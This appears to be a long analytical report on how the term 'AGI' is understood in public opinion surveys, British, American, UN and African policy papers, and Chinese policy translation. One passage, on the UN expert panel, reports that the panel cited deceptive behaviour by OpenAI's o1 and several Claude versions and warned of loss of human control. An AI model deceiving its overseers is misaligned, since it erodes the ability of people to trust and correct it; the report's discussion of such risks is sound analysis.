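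Pauketat and colleagues asked people to guess how many years it would be until someone created "the first artificial general intelligence", and used the same wording in separate questions about "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence". They defined "robots/AIs" and "large language models" in the survey, but deliberately left the terms in these three questions undefined because they wanted people to respond based on their own understanding of the words.

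Public First, a research consultancy, had run polls in Britain and the United States that March. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports the British results, and Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) report the American ones. Both reports describe the forecast as about "human level" AGI, so the standard was at least partly stated.

| Survey | Sample | Milestone | Median forecast |
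|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS supplement | 1,099 US adults | AGI, undefined | 2 years |
| AIMS supplement | The same | Human-level AI, undefined | 5 years |
| AIMS supplement | The same | Superintelligence, undefined | 5 years |
| Public First, UK | 2,003 adults | "Human level" AGI | 2030–2039 |
| Public First, US | 2,052 adults | "Human level" AGI | 2023–2029, according to the summary |

Public First's American report contradicts itself. The summary gives a median of 2023–2029 and says 28% believed human-level AGI had already arrived. The body gives 2030–2039 and 21%, in the same words as the British report. Most likely somebody adapted the British text and forgot to update that passage, which would make the summary correct. But the 28% is less certain than Britain's 21%, because the British report doesn't give conflicting figures.

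People could answer in the AIMS supplement that a milestone would never happen, and its medians leave those people out. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a research paper on the same surveys, shows that medians also depend heavily on whether they include people who thought a milestone had already happened. In the main 2023 survey, 20% said AI was already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. The median forecast for sentient AI was ten years among those who expected it in the future, but five years when the paper counted the "already" answers as zero years. The paper presents that five-year figure alongside the two years for AGI, so the AGI median very probably includes "already" answers too.

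The paper's text doesn't state how many people said AGI already existed. The number matters because the median of two years may not be what a typical person still waiting for AGI expected. If 30 out of 100 people thought AGI was already here, the median for the whole group would be about the twentieth-shortest of the other 70 people's forecasts. Most of those 70 could be expecting AGI in ten years or more.

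Sentience Institute's press release about the survey, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023), left out some of this detail. It described the AGI forecast as an estimate of when AI would have "general intelligence". That sounds like a quality existing products might acquire, whereas the survey question had asked about the creation of something new. The press release also did not mention that the survey had left the term undefined.

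No later AIMS wave shows whether the answers have changed. The 2023 supplement was a one-off, and in the next wave, in November and December 2024, respondents gave forecasts about sentient AI and about when AI welfare would be an important social issue. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared that wave's nationally representative sample with a second sample from Prolific, a website many researchers use to recruit participants. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the nationally representative sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% on Prolific. Anyone who repeats the AGI question with a different kind of sample could therefore mistake a difference between samples for a change in public understanding.

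### Did people think AGI was less than human-level AI?

In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the institute interpreted the responses to mean that the typical American adult expected AI to become general first and reach human level shortly afterwards. It warned that respondents saw no definitions and that wording affects answers. If this interpretation is right, the public was using AGI much as Agüera y Arcas did, for a system that can do many things, but not necessarily well.

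The terms themselves make this somewhat plausible. "Human-level" and "superintelligence" both describe how good a system is, but "general" doesn't, so a person who had never heard of AGI might reasonably think it was the least impressive of the three. Forecasts from the time also fit this interpretation. In December 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in 2032 under a demanding definition and in 2026 under a weaker one. The public's estimate of two years is close to the forecast for the weaker version.

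However, separate medians can't show that most people expect AGI before human-level AI. Suppose three people forecast AGI in one, two and ten years, and human-level AI in one, five and ten years. The medians are two and five, as in the survey, but only the second person expects AGI first. Researchers could test the interpretation by comparing each person's answers in the data the institute has published.

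Another plausible explanation is that people guessed. The question told them to, and it had no "not sure" option. When the main survey offered that option on whether AI could ever be sentient, 38% chose it. AGI was probably no more familiar than sentience, which the AIMS survey had at least defined. Many people with no opinion about AGI may therefore have just typed in a small number.

If everyone had ignored the wording and guessed, the three medians should have been about the same. But the difference between two and five years may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to guess round numbers such as one, two, five or ten. If 51% answered two years or less for AGI and 49% did so for human-level AI, the medians could be two and five even though nearly everybody gave the same answer to both questions. With a sample of this size, a difference of two percentage points could easily be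 chance.

The wording could also have produced a real difference even if no respondent had a concept of AGI. "Artificial general intelligence" contains the words "artificial" and "intelligence", so someone reading quickly might think the question was about AI in general, which already existed. The survey contains some evidence of careless answers. About 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it, so some people seem to have agreed with both.

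Respondents may also have picked up an idea of AGI from the survey itself. The questions about risk and regulation came before the forecasts, and one was whether people supported banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The phrase could imply that all AGI is smarter than humans, or that only some is. People who took it the first way and remembered it should not have forecast AGI before human-level AI, but others might have taken it the second way or forgotten it by then. The 63% who supported the ban may have been reacting mainly to the words "smarter than humans".

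Public First's polls suggest that people could believe AGI was near, or already here, without thinking of it as less than human. Even with "human level" in the description, 21% of British adults said AGI had already been developed. Some people clearly had a low standard for human-level intelligence. When asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, 46% of British respondents chose holding a conversation with a human, which ChatGPT could already do. The American median doesn't show whether people thought of AGI as less than human either, because its range of 2023–2029 includes both the two-year and the five-year forecast from the AIMS survey.

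The AIMS result therefore seems more likely to reflect unfamiliarity with the term than a shared belief that AGI is less than human-level AI. The wording probably pushed some guesses for AGI downwards. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking randomly assigned groups the same forecasting question about AGI with a definition, AGI without one, or an invented term such as "artificial integrated intelligence". If the median answer for the invented term were also two years, the original result would mostly be guesswork. The AIMS supplement used this kind of check when it asked whether people had heard of AI companies that didn't exist. The experiment should also offer a "not sure" option and ask people to explain AGI in their own words before they see a definition.

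The surveys cast some doubt on the idea that the public had merged AGI with superintelligence, at least by 2023. If most people had thought the two were the same, they should have given the same forecast for both. But the forecasts are a weak test of what people understood, because superintelligence and human-level AI got identical medians even though their names should make the difference obvious. Agüera y Arcas was also speaking three years later and may have had people in the industry in mind.

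His remark about consciousness has better support. When asked what would make an AI as smart as a human, 49% of respondents in Britain chose the ability to feel emotions, the most common answer. Creativity got 44%, and discovering a new scientific idea got 37%. Pennachin and Goertzel had also written about software with feelings, but emotions are not part of OpenAI's Charter or DeepMind's levels. A company could therefore announce that it had met either standard, and many people would still not think its system was as smart as a human.

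## What do governments and international bodies mean by AGI?

Between 2023 and 2025, policy papers from Britain, the United States and international expert groups either treated AGI as a future technology or did not use the term. They did not call ChatGPT or similar products AGI. A May 2026 presentation to a council of former UN General Assembly presidents came closest, noting that "some say" an early form had arrived. The bigger change was that some official advisers began to say governments should prepare for AGI within a few years. Governments themselves mostly wrote about "frontier AI" or "general-purpose AI".

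These papers bind nobody, so their drafters could afford looser definitions than a statute would need.

### Britain's preference for "frontier AI"

The British government published two papers in October 2023, just before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Neither stated government policy. The main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, defined its subject as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its examples were the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

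This definition compares models with one another, not with people, so officials could bring ChatGPT within the summit's scope without deciding how intelligent it was. But the word "today's" is ambiguous. If it means October 2023, the category keeps growing until it includes cheap, ordinary models. If it means the day someone reads the definition, GPT-4 no longer qualifies, although it can still do everything it did in 2023.

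The discussion paper uses the term AGI only in the titles of works it cites. It describes the idea in a passage on "highly autonomous AI agents" that could do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts. This nearly matches the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which the paper cites elsewhere, but the bar is slightly higher because the Charter refers only to "humans". The paper presents such agents as a future possibility, reporting that several companies thought they might build them within the decade and that many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match people generally within twenty years.

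The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) defines AGI as a machine's ability to achieve "human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks". Its glossary lists "strong AI" and "broad AI" as synonyms, although "broad AI" suggests a wide range of abilities without any particular level of skill.

The Government Office for Science, which wrote the annex, consulted more than 50 experts. Their estimates of when an initial AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office warned that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that the investment companies attract depends partly on how powerful their models seem. It also predicted that people would dispute whether any given system was AGI because experts defined the term differently, as happened with GPT-6 Astra three years later.

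The office concluded that a focus on AGI "may not be productive". It reasoned that a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can do as well as a human. A model that gave serious help with a chemical weapon would be dangerous even if it were bad at unrelated tasks. This argument is good for weapons but less convincing for jobs. A labour ministry has reason to care about breadth, because a system that can do most office tasks threatens more jobs than one that excels at a few.

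The annex also used its preferred term, "frontier AI", inconsistently. Its definition included the best models of 2023, but it also said that future systems would need better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". A few paragraphs later, it listed the same abilities as requirements under most definitions of AGI, so "frontier AI" had evidently taken on some of the meaning of "AGI".

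### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed AGI as a national goal in its November 2024 annual report. The report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024) recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, this was the top recommendation of the Commission's 32.

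The Commission wanted the government to be able to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the US system for allocating defence supplies. Suppliers must fill DX orders before others, so a chipmaker might have had to serve the AGI project ahead of its commercial customers.

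The recommendation says that AGI is "generally defined" as systems that are as good as or better than humans "across all cognitive domains" and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two halves of this definition set different standards. A system that equalled people in every domain would pass the first half and fail the second, which comes close to describing superintelligence. It is stricter even than the category that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls "top human-expert dominating AI", where a system only has to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. (MeriTalk quotes the definition with "usurp" instead of "surpass", which makes AGI sound like a coup.)

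The difference between the two halves of the definition would matter if Congress funded the programme. Under the second half, officials could declare success only after showing that the sharpest human no longer outperformed the system at any task. Under the first half, they might be able to declare it years earlier. OpenAI and Microsoft had spent years negotiating over a similar problem, although their wording was far less ambiguous.

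The chapter's key findings also give little support for the Commission's proposal that the United States race for AGI in particular. The findings on AI compare the United States and China in chips, cloud computing, models and data, and conclude that the United States leads in models. They don't mention AGI or report that China has a programme to build it. China may have had one, but whether it did depends partly on how to translate a Chinese policy term.

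The Commission was still promoting the idea the following February, when Axios (2025) interviewed two of its members about the plan to be the first to achieve AGI. Axios noted broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating the AI industry.

### The White House plan

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) eight months after the Commission's report. The plan describes a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race, but never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It refers to "frontier models", "frontier AI systems" and "the most powerful AI systems" without defining any of them.

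The administration probably avoided the term because its idea of winning differed from the Commission's. The Commission's race would end when somebody acquired AGI. The White House wanted the United States to have the largest AI ecosystem, to sell American technology to its allies, and to get more businesses and agencies using AI. It saw slow adoption, not a shortage of models, as the main obstacle at home, and there is little need for a word for a future threshold when the task is, for example, getting hospitals to use existing software. Modesty can't be the reason, since the plan promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once".

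The plan covers both existing and future systems. It directs federal agencies to give staff whose work could benefit access to frontier language models, meaning products already on sale. It warns that the most powerful systems may create new national security risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and calls on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to test for them.

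*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praises that section. Testers can measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen without agreeing on whether the model is AGI. The British annex had recommended much the same approach, although the British government had a rather different attitude to regulation.

### "General-purpose AI" and AGI

Thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated representatives to contribute to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. The report covers general-purpose AI, which it says is "not to be confused with" AGI. It says AGI has no universal definition but typically means "a potential future AI" that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Several existing models, by contrast, already counted as general-purpose AI.

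Australia's Department of Industry, in *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and translating. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig meant something close to this by "AGI" in 2023. The Safety Report uses "general-purpose AI" for systems with this generality and "AGI" for those that also perform at a human level.

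The distinction between general-purpose AI and artificial general intelligence is useful, but the names look almost identical and people confuse them. The second edition of the safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes it as an assessment of general-purpose AI by over 100 experts. But heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026* defined general-purpose AI as "models and systems of general artificial intelligence".

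A literal reader of that would think an international panel had studied AGI and found that it already existed. Heise is a German news site, so the phrase may be an accident of translation. Still, it shows how today's models can come to be called AGI without anyone arguing that the label fits.

### Advice to the UN

The international document that relies most on the term AGI is *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, an expert report of May 2025. The Millennium Project announced its release in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly convened the panel. The Council consists of the Assembly's former presidents, as explained in the blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025). It does not speak for member states. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like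 Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* nevertheless reported that the United Nations had issued a warning.

Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, which studies long-term global issues, reviewed the report for the Council in a set of slides from May 2026. The panel had recommended a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, and four further steps for it to consider:

- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments
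- a system for certifying that an AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets shared aims and leaves details for later
- a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency

The panel placed AGI in the near future. It wrote that many leading experts thought the dangers, including loss of human control, could arise within the decade. It cited deceptive behaviour by OpenAI's o1 and several versions of Claude as a warning of what AGI might do, without calling these models AGI.

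A certification system would need a more precise definition of AGI than an observatory would. An observatory could publish several measures of progress and let governments judge, but with certification somebody would have to decide which products needed a certificate. Glenn's slides, which divide AGI into three stages, show how difficult that would be. "Early AGI" equals or surpasses human intelligence in "diverse cognitive tasks". "Mid AGI" can rewrite its own code and improve itself, which Glenn thought might happen in two to five years. "Later AGI" is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control.

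Under the first stage, Glenn adds, "By this definition, some say we have achieved AGI." He doesn't endorse the claim or name a product in the slides, but the claim is plausible because the definition requires only "diverse" tasks, which need not be most tasks. AGI at the third stage is hard to distinguish from superintelligence. Glenn's scale therefore combines both of the opposing changes in the term's meaning since 2022, and a certificate for AGI might apply to an office chatbot or to a machine that nobody can switch off.

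One slide, titled "What the Top AGI Experts Say", quotes Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies trying to build advanced AI. It reports, for example, that Altman's estimated date for AGI had moved from 2030 to 2028. The four executives know things about their own models that outsiders don't, but the British annex had warned that people in their position have strong incentives to talk up progress. The slide's only other item is a survey of AI researchers about the risk of extinction.

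In August 2025, UN member states instead created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The stated aims were to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides. The United Nations held a briefing on the panel's preliminary report before the first dialogue, scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva.

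Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the new panel and had also served on the AGI panel, told Glenn's group that the new panel had "unfortunately no AGI working group". One of its working groups did cover misalignment, in which AI pursues the wrong goals. Bengio said that ordinary academics, as well as people with ties to industry, resisted subjects that members considered more hypothetical. Glenn listed an AGI working group among the ideas for discussion.

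### African strategies

Governments that mostly buy AI from abroad have less reason to ask who will build AGI first. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read in full the strategies and policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They graded the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific they were about implementation.

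All fourteen strategies strongly emphasize development. Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety varies much more, from high in Nigeria and Morocco to low in six countries, including Egypt and Senegal. The risks the strategies discuss are mostly ones that existing systems can cause, such as disinformation, privacy breaches, biased algorithms and lost jobs. They pay little attention to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems.

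Iluobe and Selvan did not track whether any of these governments used the term AGI, so a strategy could include a paragraph on it and still get the same grades. But if a government had made AGI its main industrial goal, they would probably have mentioned it, since they read each strategy in full to identify its priorities. The term is most likely to appear in Morocco's strategy, because they judged that Morocco had gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI. A word search of the fourteen documents would show whether any of them use the term.

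Governments and international bodies may well use the term AGI rarely. For example, a health ministry considering an AI tool for rural clinics needs to know whether the tool works in local languages, what it costs and how often it is wrong, none of which depends on whether it counts as AGI.

### Definitions and deadlines

The documents that discuss AGI agree that it concerns cognitive ability, but not on how much of it a system needs.

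| Date | Document | Main term | Meaning given to AGI | Is AGI here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | UK discussion paper | Frontier AI | Term not used | Not discussed by name |
| October 2023 | UK annex | Frontier AI | Human level or higher at most cognitive tasks | No |
| November 2024 | USCC | AGI | Better than the sharpest minds at every task | No |
| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report* | General-purpose AI | Human level or higher at all or almost all cognitive tasks | No |
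| July 2025 | White House plan | Frontier AI | Term not used | Not discussed |
| May 2026 | Glenn's slides | AGI | Three stages, starting with human level at "diverse" tasks | "Some say" the first stage is |

A system that does as well as a typical person at 80% of cognitive tasks and worse at the rest would be AGI according to the British annex, because 80% is most, and probably "early AGI" according to Glenn. It would fall short of the Safety Report's definition and far short of the Commission's. A system that beats every human at everything except writing novels would meet the Safety Report's definition too, but still not the Commission's.

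By late 2026 the leading models arguably met the British definition of 2023, so an official could have called one of them AGI under the government's existing wording. Unlike the definition in OpenAI's Charter, none of these definitions requires a system to be autonomous or to do economically valuable work, although according to the annex, most definitions would require more autonomy than the models of 2023 had.

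Expectations about timing seem to have changed more than definitions. In 2023 the British annex stressed that AGI was not inevitable and included "never" among the experts' forecasts. A year later the Commission wanted Congress to acquire it, and by 2026 Glenn told former UN presidents that self-improving AGI could be two to five years away. However, these groups had different purposes. The Commission was always likely to see a race because its subject was rivalry with China, and a panel on AGI was always likely to consider AGI important.

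The bodies that centred their plans on AGI could only give advice. Those with more power to act did not adopt their wording. The White House left the term out of its strategy, and the General Assembly set up a panel on AI rather than AGI. The International AI Safety Report offers the closest to a fair comparison over time, because the same project produced the 2025 and 2026 editions, and both were about general-purpose AI.

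## Does China's policy term mean AGI?

Chinese officials use the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which some translators render as AGI and others as general-purpose AI. Officials usually seem to mean something closer to "broadly capable AI". They have applied the term both to the large language models that Chinese companies already sell and to a more general kind of AI that is still a research goal. The main policy passages that use it don't require a system to match humans.

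### What the characters mean

In 通用人工智能, the last four characters, 人工智能, are the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. 人工 means "artificial" and 智能 means "intelligence". The first two characters, 通用, mean "general" or "universal". 用 alone means "use", and Chinese speakers apply 通用 to things that serve many purposes, such as a part that fits several machines. Its opposite is 专用, "for a special use". The most literal translation is therefore "general artificial intelligence", but "general-purpose AI", the EU's legal term for versatile models, is also natural.

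In "artificial general intelligence", the word "general" sits next to "intelligence" and brings to mind the general mental ability of humans, whereas in the Chinese term it describes artificial intelligence as a whole. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and colleagues considered the Chinese word order an advantage. They wanted to drop the English term because people associated it with consciousness, emotion and other human traits that a capable machine might not need. A Chinese version with the English word order, 人工通用智能, exists, but they found it far less common.

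The term's history, however, supports reading it as AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang told The Diplomat that Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that Ben Goertzel was popularising as AGI. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, but kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI". This shows what one researcher meant, but officials who took up the phrase years later could easily have meant something simpler, since its everyday words suggest a tool with many uses.

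Chinese scholars have noticed the ambiguity too. In *论通用人工智能之"通"* ("On the 'general' in general AI"), the philosopher Yan Hongxiu writes that AI can be called general either because it isn't confined to one field or because it resembles human intelligence. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of general AI"), Liu finds no consistent definition among technical writers in different fields.

### From a research topic to the Politburo

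China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan in July 2017 that aimed to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. Stanford University's DigiChina project published the plan in English as *Full Translation* (2017). The phrase "general artificial intelligence" appears in one of the plan's research topics, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory".

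People have read a lot into this short phrase. CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research* states that the plan announced China's intent to create "broadly capable" AI, "also called" AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes the phrase as evidence that general intelligence was a core research target, then states that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term. The plan did use the term, but in a line about mathematical theory that did not commit China to building anything. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, notes that the 2017 plan and later documents rarely mentioned general systems.

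Local officials took more interest. In 2020 the Beijing city government and national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which set out to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, much as early researchers understood AGI. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* reports that the city began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021. It also mentions a 2019 opinion piece in a prosecutors' newspaper about who would be criminally responsible for what "AGI robots" did.

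The term reached the top of Chinese politics on 28 April 2023, when the Politburo, a group of 24 senior officials, met to discuss the economy. The official summary included this sentence:

要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险。

It can be translated in two ways:

- We must attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence, create an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks.
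- We must attach importance to developing general-purpose AI, create an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks.

A foreign official reading the first version might conclude that China's leaders had endorsed the goal of building machines as intelligent as people. "Preventing risks" would suggest keeping such machines under control, so the official might recommend a rival programme or talks on a treaty. The same official reading the second version would probably conclude that China wanted its own equivalents of ChatGPT. The risks would then be more familiar, such as false information and leaked data, and the official's report might go to the trade ministry instead of the defence ministry. Neither version mentions a budget, a deadline or a race.

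The context favours the second version. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and the sentence before the one that used the term was about electric vehicles, charging stations and the power grid. State newspapers then explained the term. High Capacity, a newsletter, reports that the People's Daily contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which can do only specific tasks. The Economic Daily, which Heide quotes, defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition goes beyond versatility and recalls the early AGI researchers' emphasis on learning, but it does not use human ability as a benchmark.

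English-language reports made the sentence sound more dramatic. ChinaTalk translated the phrase as "general artificial intelligence" but put "Xi Talks AGI" in its headline. Jiang and Feng also wrote "AGI", though they defined it modestly.

### What Beijing paid for

Within weeks, the Beijing city government published measures to promote 通用人工智能 and a plan for an industry partnership. These documents are a better guide to what officials meant than the Politburo's single sentence, because they specify what the city would support. Heide describes four kinds of help and oversight:

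- **Computing power:** Alibaba's cloud company and a Beijing supercomputing centre would pool and subsidise it, apparently with priority for local teams developing large models. The city called the need "urgent" and planned to draw on the neighbouring regions of Tianjin and Hebei as well.
- **Data:** A partnership with nine initial members would supply training data, alongside a trading platform and a system for crowdsourcing the labelling of data.
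- **Algorithms:** Research institutes would work on efficiency, reasoning and agents, and on alternative ways to develop general AI.
- **Evaluation:** Independent non-profit groups would create tests for models. Regulators would carry out security assessments of models that could influence public opinion on a large scale.

Most of this is what a company needs to train and release a chatbot. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the measures also promoted the use of general AI in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. But another part was "exploring new paths" towards general AI, through robots and brain-inspired systems.

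Neither translation is quite right, but "broadly capable AI" makes sense in both places. If the phrase meant only human-level AI, Beijing was organising an industry partnership around a product that did not exist. Exploring new paths to it would have been unnecessary if it meant only large language models, which companies already knew how to make. Large models were the leading example of broadly capable AI, but researchers might later find a better one.

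Beijing's policy therefore applied the term to existing technology, and other Chinese sources did too. In December 2023, Anhui province co-hosted a national competition for applications of general AI, which drew more than 300 project teams. Some of the winners could get large provincial subsidies. The term must have covered existing technology, since teams were entering applications of it. China Electronics News (2024), an industry newspaper, wrote that AI had already entered a stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models". CCID (2025), a state research institute, used the size of the language model market to describe the state of the 通用人工智能 industry.

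Other Chinese writers use the same characters for a future technology. In *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) put "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term and discuss its future separately from today's generative AI. In *Moving from GPT to AGI*, Lü, Li and Chen (2024) see early signs of a future AGI in GPT models. One of the three worked at a centre under China's main economic planning agency, so the difference in usage isn't simply between officials and academics.

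### The "AI+" opinions and the five-year plan

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) is a set of policy "opinions" on spreading AI through the economy. Its main targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also supports AI chips, very large computing clusters and research into several kinds of model. The term 通用人工智能 does not appear in the targets or in the sections on models, data and computing power.

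The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless describes these as "AGI-linked targets", because it treats large models and agents as AGI or as steps towards it. If AGI means any capable large model, it is central to Chinese policy, but also to the policy of any country that wants to use chatbots in its hospitals. A target for how many people use smart devices is not evidence of a plan to build AGI in the sense of human-level AI.

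The term returned in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's priorities until 2030. Euclera's English translation reads "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", at the end of a sentence encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is wrong if the Chinese term is what counts, since the 2017 plan also used it. But a five-year plan carries more weight. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the consultancy Concordia AI, points out that these plans shape budgets and officials' incentives for years.

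In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, translated the term as "artificial general intelligence". The writer Johanna Costigan translated it as "general-purpose AI" and argued that the Chinese term is about the tool's uses, while American definitions of AGI stress human-like intelligence.

The surrounding text partly supports Triolo. The next sentence calls for developing general-purpose large language models, which China already had. If "general AI" meant the same thing, there would be little reason to explore pathways towards it, so the plan seems to mean something beyond current models. Costigan agrees that "pathways" implies a longer-term goal. She also notes that the government's annual work report, which sets nearer-term priorities, left the term out.

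In the plan's list of frontier science projects, the AI entry covers chips, basic software, model design and algorithms, but not general AI. The brain science entry, in Euclera's translation, includes building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This project is arguably closer to a mention of AGI than the clause about pathways, because the system would imitate the brain and not merely have many uses. Costigan thought the pathways clause was as close as the plan came to mentioning AGI. The brain science entry doesn't give a budget for the system or specify how capable it must be.

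| Document | Use of the term | What the document supports or requires | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 national plan | Mathematical models and theory | Basic research | A research topic |
| April 2023 Politburo summary | "Attach importance" to it | Nothing specific | Broadly capable AI, such as ChatGPT |
| May 2023 Beijing measures | In the title | Computing power, data, research and security assessments | Large models and possible successors |
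| August 2025 "AI+" opinions | Not in the targets | Adoption of devices and agents | Not applicable |
| March 2026 five-year plan | "Exploring pathways" to it | Research into several kinds of AI | Something beyond current models |

### Are the two terms interchangeable?

Hannas and Chang told Kuo that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms "used interchangeably", often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. They considered the matter settled and said both countries were "talking the same endgame".

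But in a 2022 study of hundreds of documents, Hannas and colleagues had concluded that the Chinese term referred to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might turn out less capable than humans, comparable or better. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example of the trend towards general AI. Hannas and Chang may have changed their minds as they read more, or they may have been using "AGI" more loosely in the interview. Either way, a search for AI that might turn out less capable than humans isn't obviously the same endgame as OpenAI's.

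The bracketed "AGI" is good evidence of what the policy term means in documents that contain it, such as the article by Miao and colleagues, but neither the Politburo's sentence nor the five-year plan's clause has that gloss. The gloss also leaves open which meaning of AGI the writer has in mind, and a writer may treat the two terms as interchangeable because both are vague.

Always translating the term as "general-purpose AI" also causes mistakes. CSET's translators used that phrase when translating an interview with Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Their note, which cites the 2022 study, explains that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. But Zhu told Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, that such a system must be able to do unlimited tasks, identify for itself what needs doing, and make decisions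 based on its own values. He wanted it to reason in ways compatible with human thought, and rejected the idea that general AI is just large models with plenty of data and computing power. A reader who sees "general-purpose AI" could easily think he was describing a better chatbot. Zhu also criticizes how the English term is used, saying in *What is AGI*, a March 2026 post on the newsletter Geopolitechs, that most people at companies who talk about AGI use it to raise money and attract attention.

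The best evidence that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI comes from research institutes like Zhu's. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that leading state-funded institutes are exploring alternatives to large models as routes to AGI. In April 2025, Shanghai began a programme that covered robots, brain-inspired systems and three other branches of general AI. The Jamestown Foundation is right that such work has government support, but it has not shown that AGI is central to China's strategy. That would require separating funding for AGI from funding for AI as a whole, which nobody in this dispute has done.

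Officials' omissions are also weak evidence. Xinhua's official report on an April 2025 Politburo session on AI, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), stressed self-reliance and practical applications. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Helen Toner of CSET noted that the report mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence, but that it also didn't mention large language models, which clearly interested the government. Another contributor, Kristy Loke, gave a stronger reason to doubt that China was racing to AGI. She wrote that after ChatGPT's release, the government had worked on market reform and on access to computing power and data, and had not put key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

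### Did translation feed the idea of a race?

Many American politicians and executives describe the United States and China as racing to AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out that this description assumes China is sprinting towards AGI too. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story powerful but misleading. In *China’s AI Strategy* (2025), Rinehart argues that China is competing to spread AI through its economy. He quotes a report that some delegates to China's annual political meetings cheered for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but that a year later most considered AGI a distant goal. Some people in Chinese politics were therefore discussing something much like the American idea of AGI, even if it did not become the main policy.

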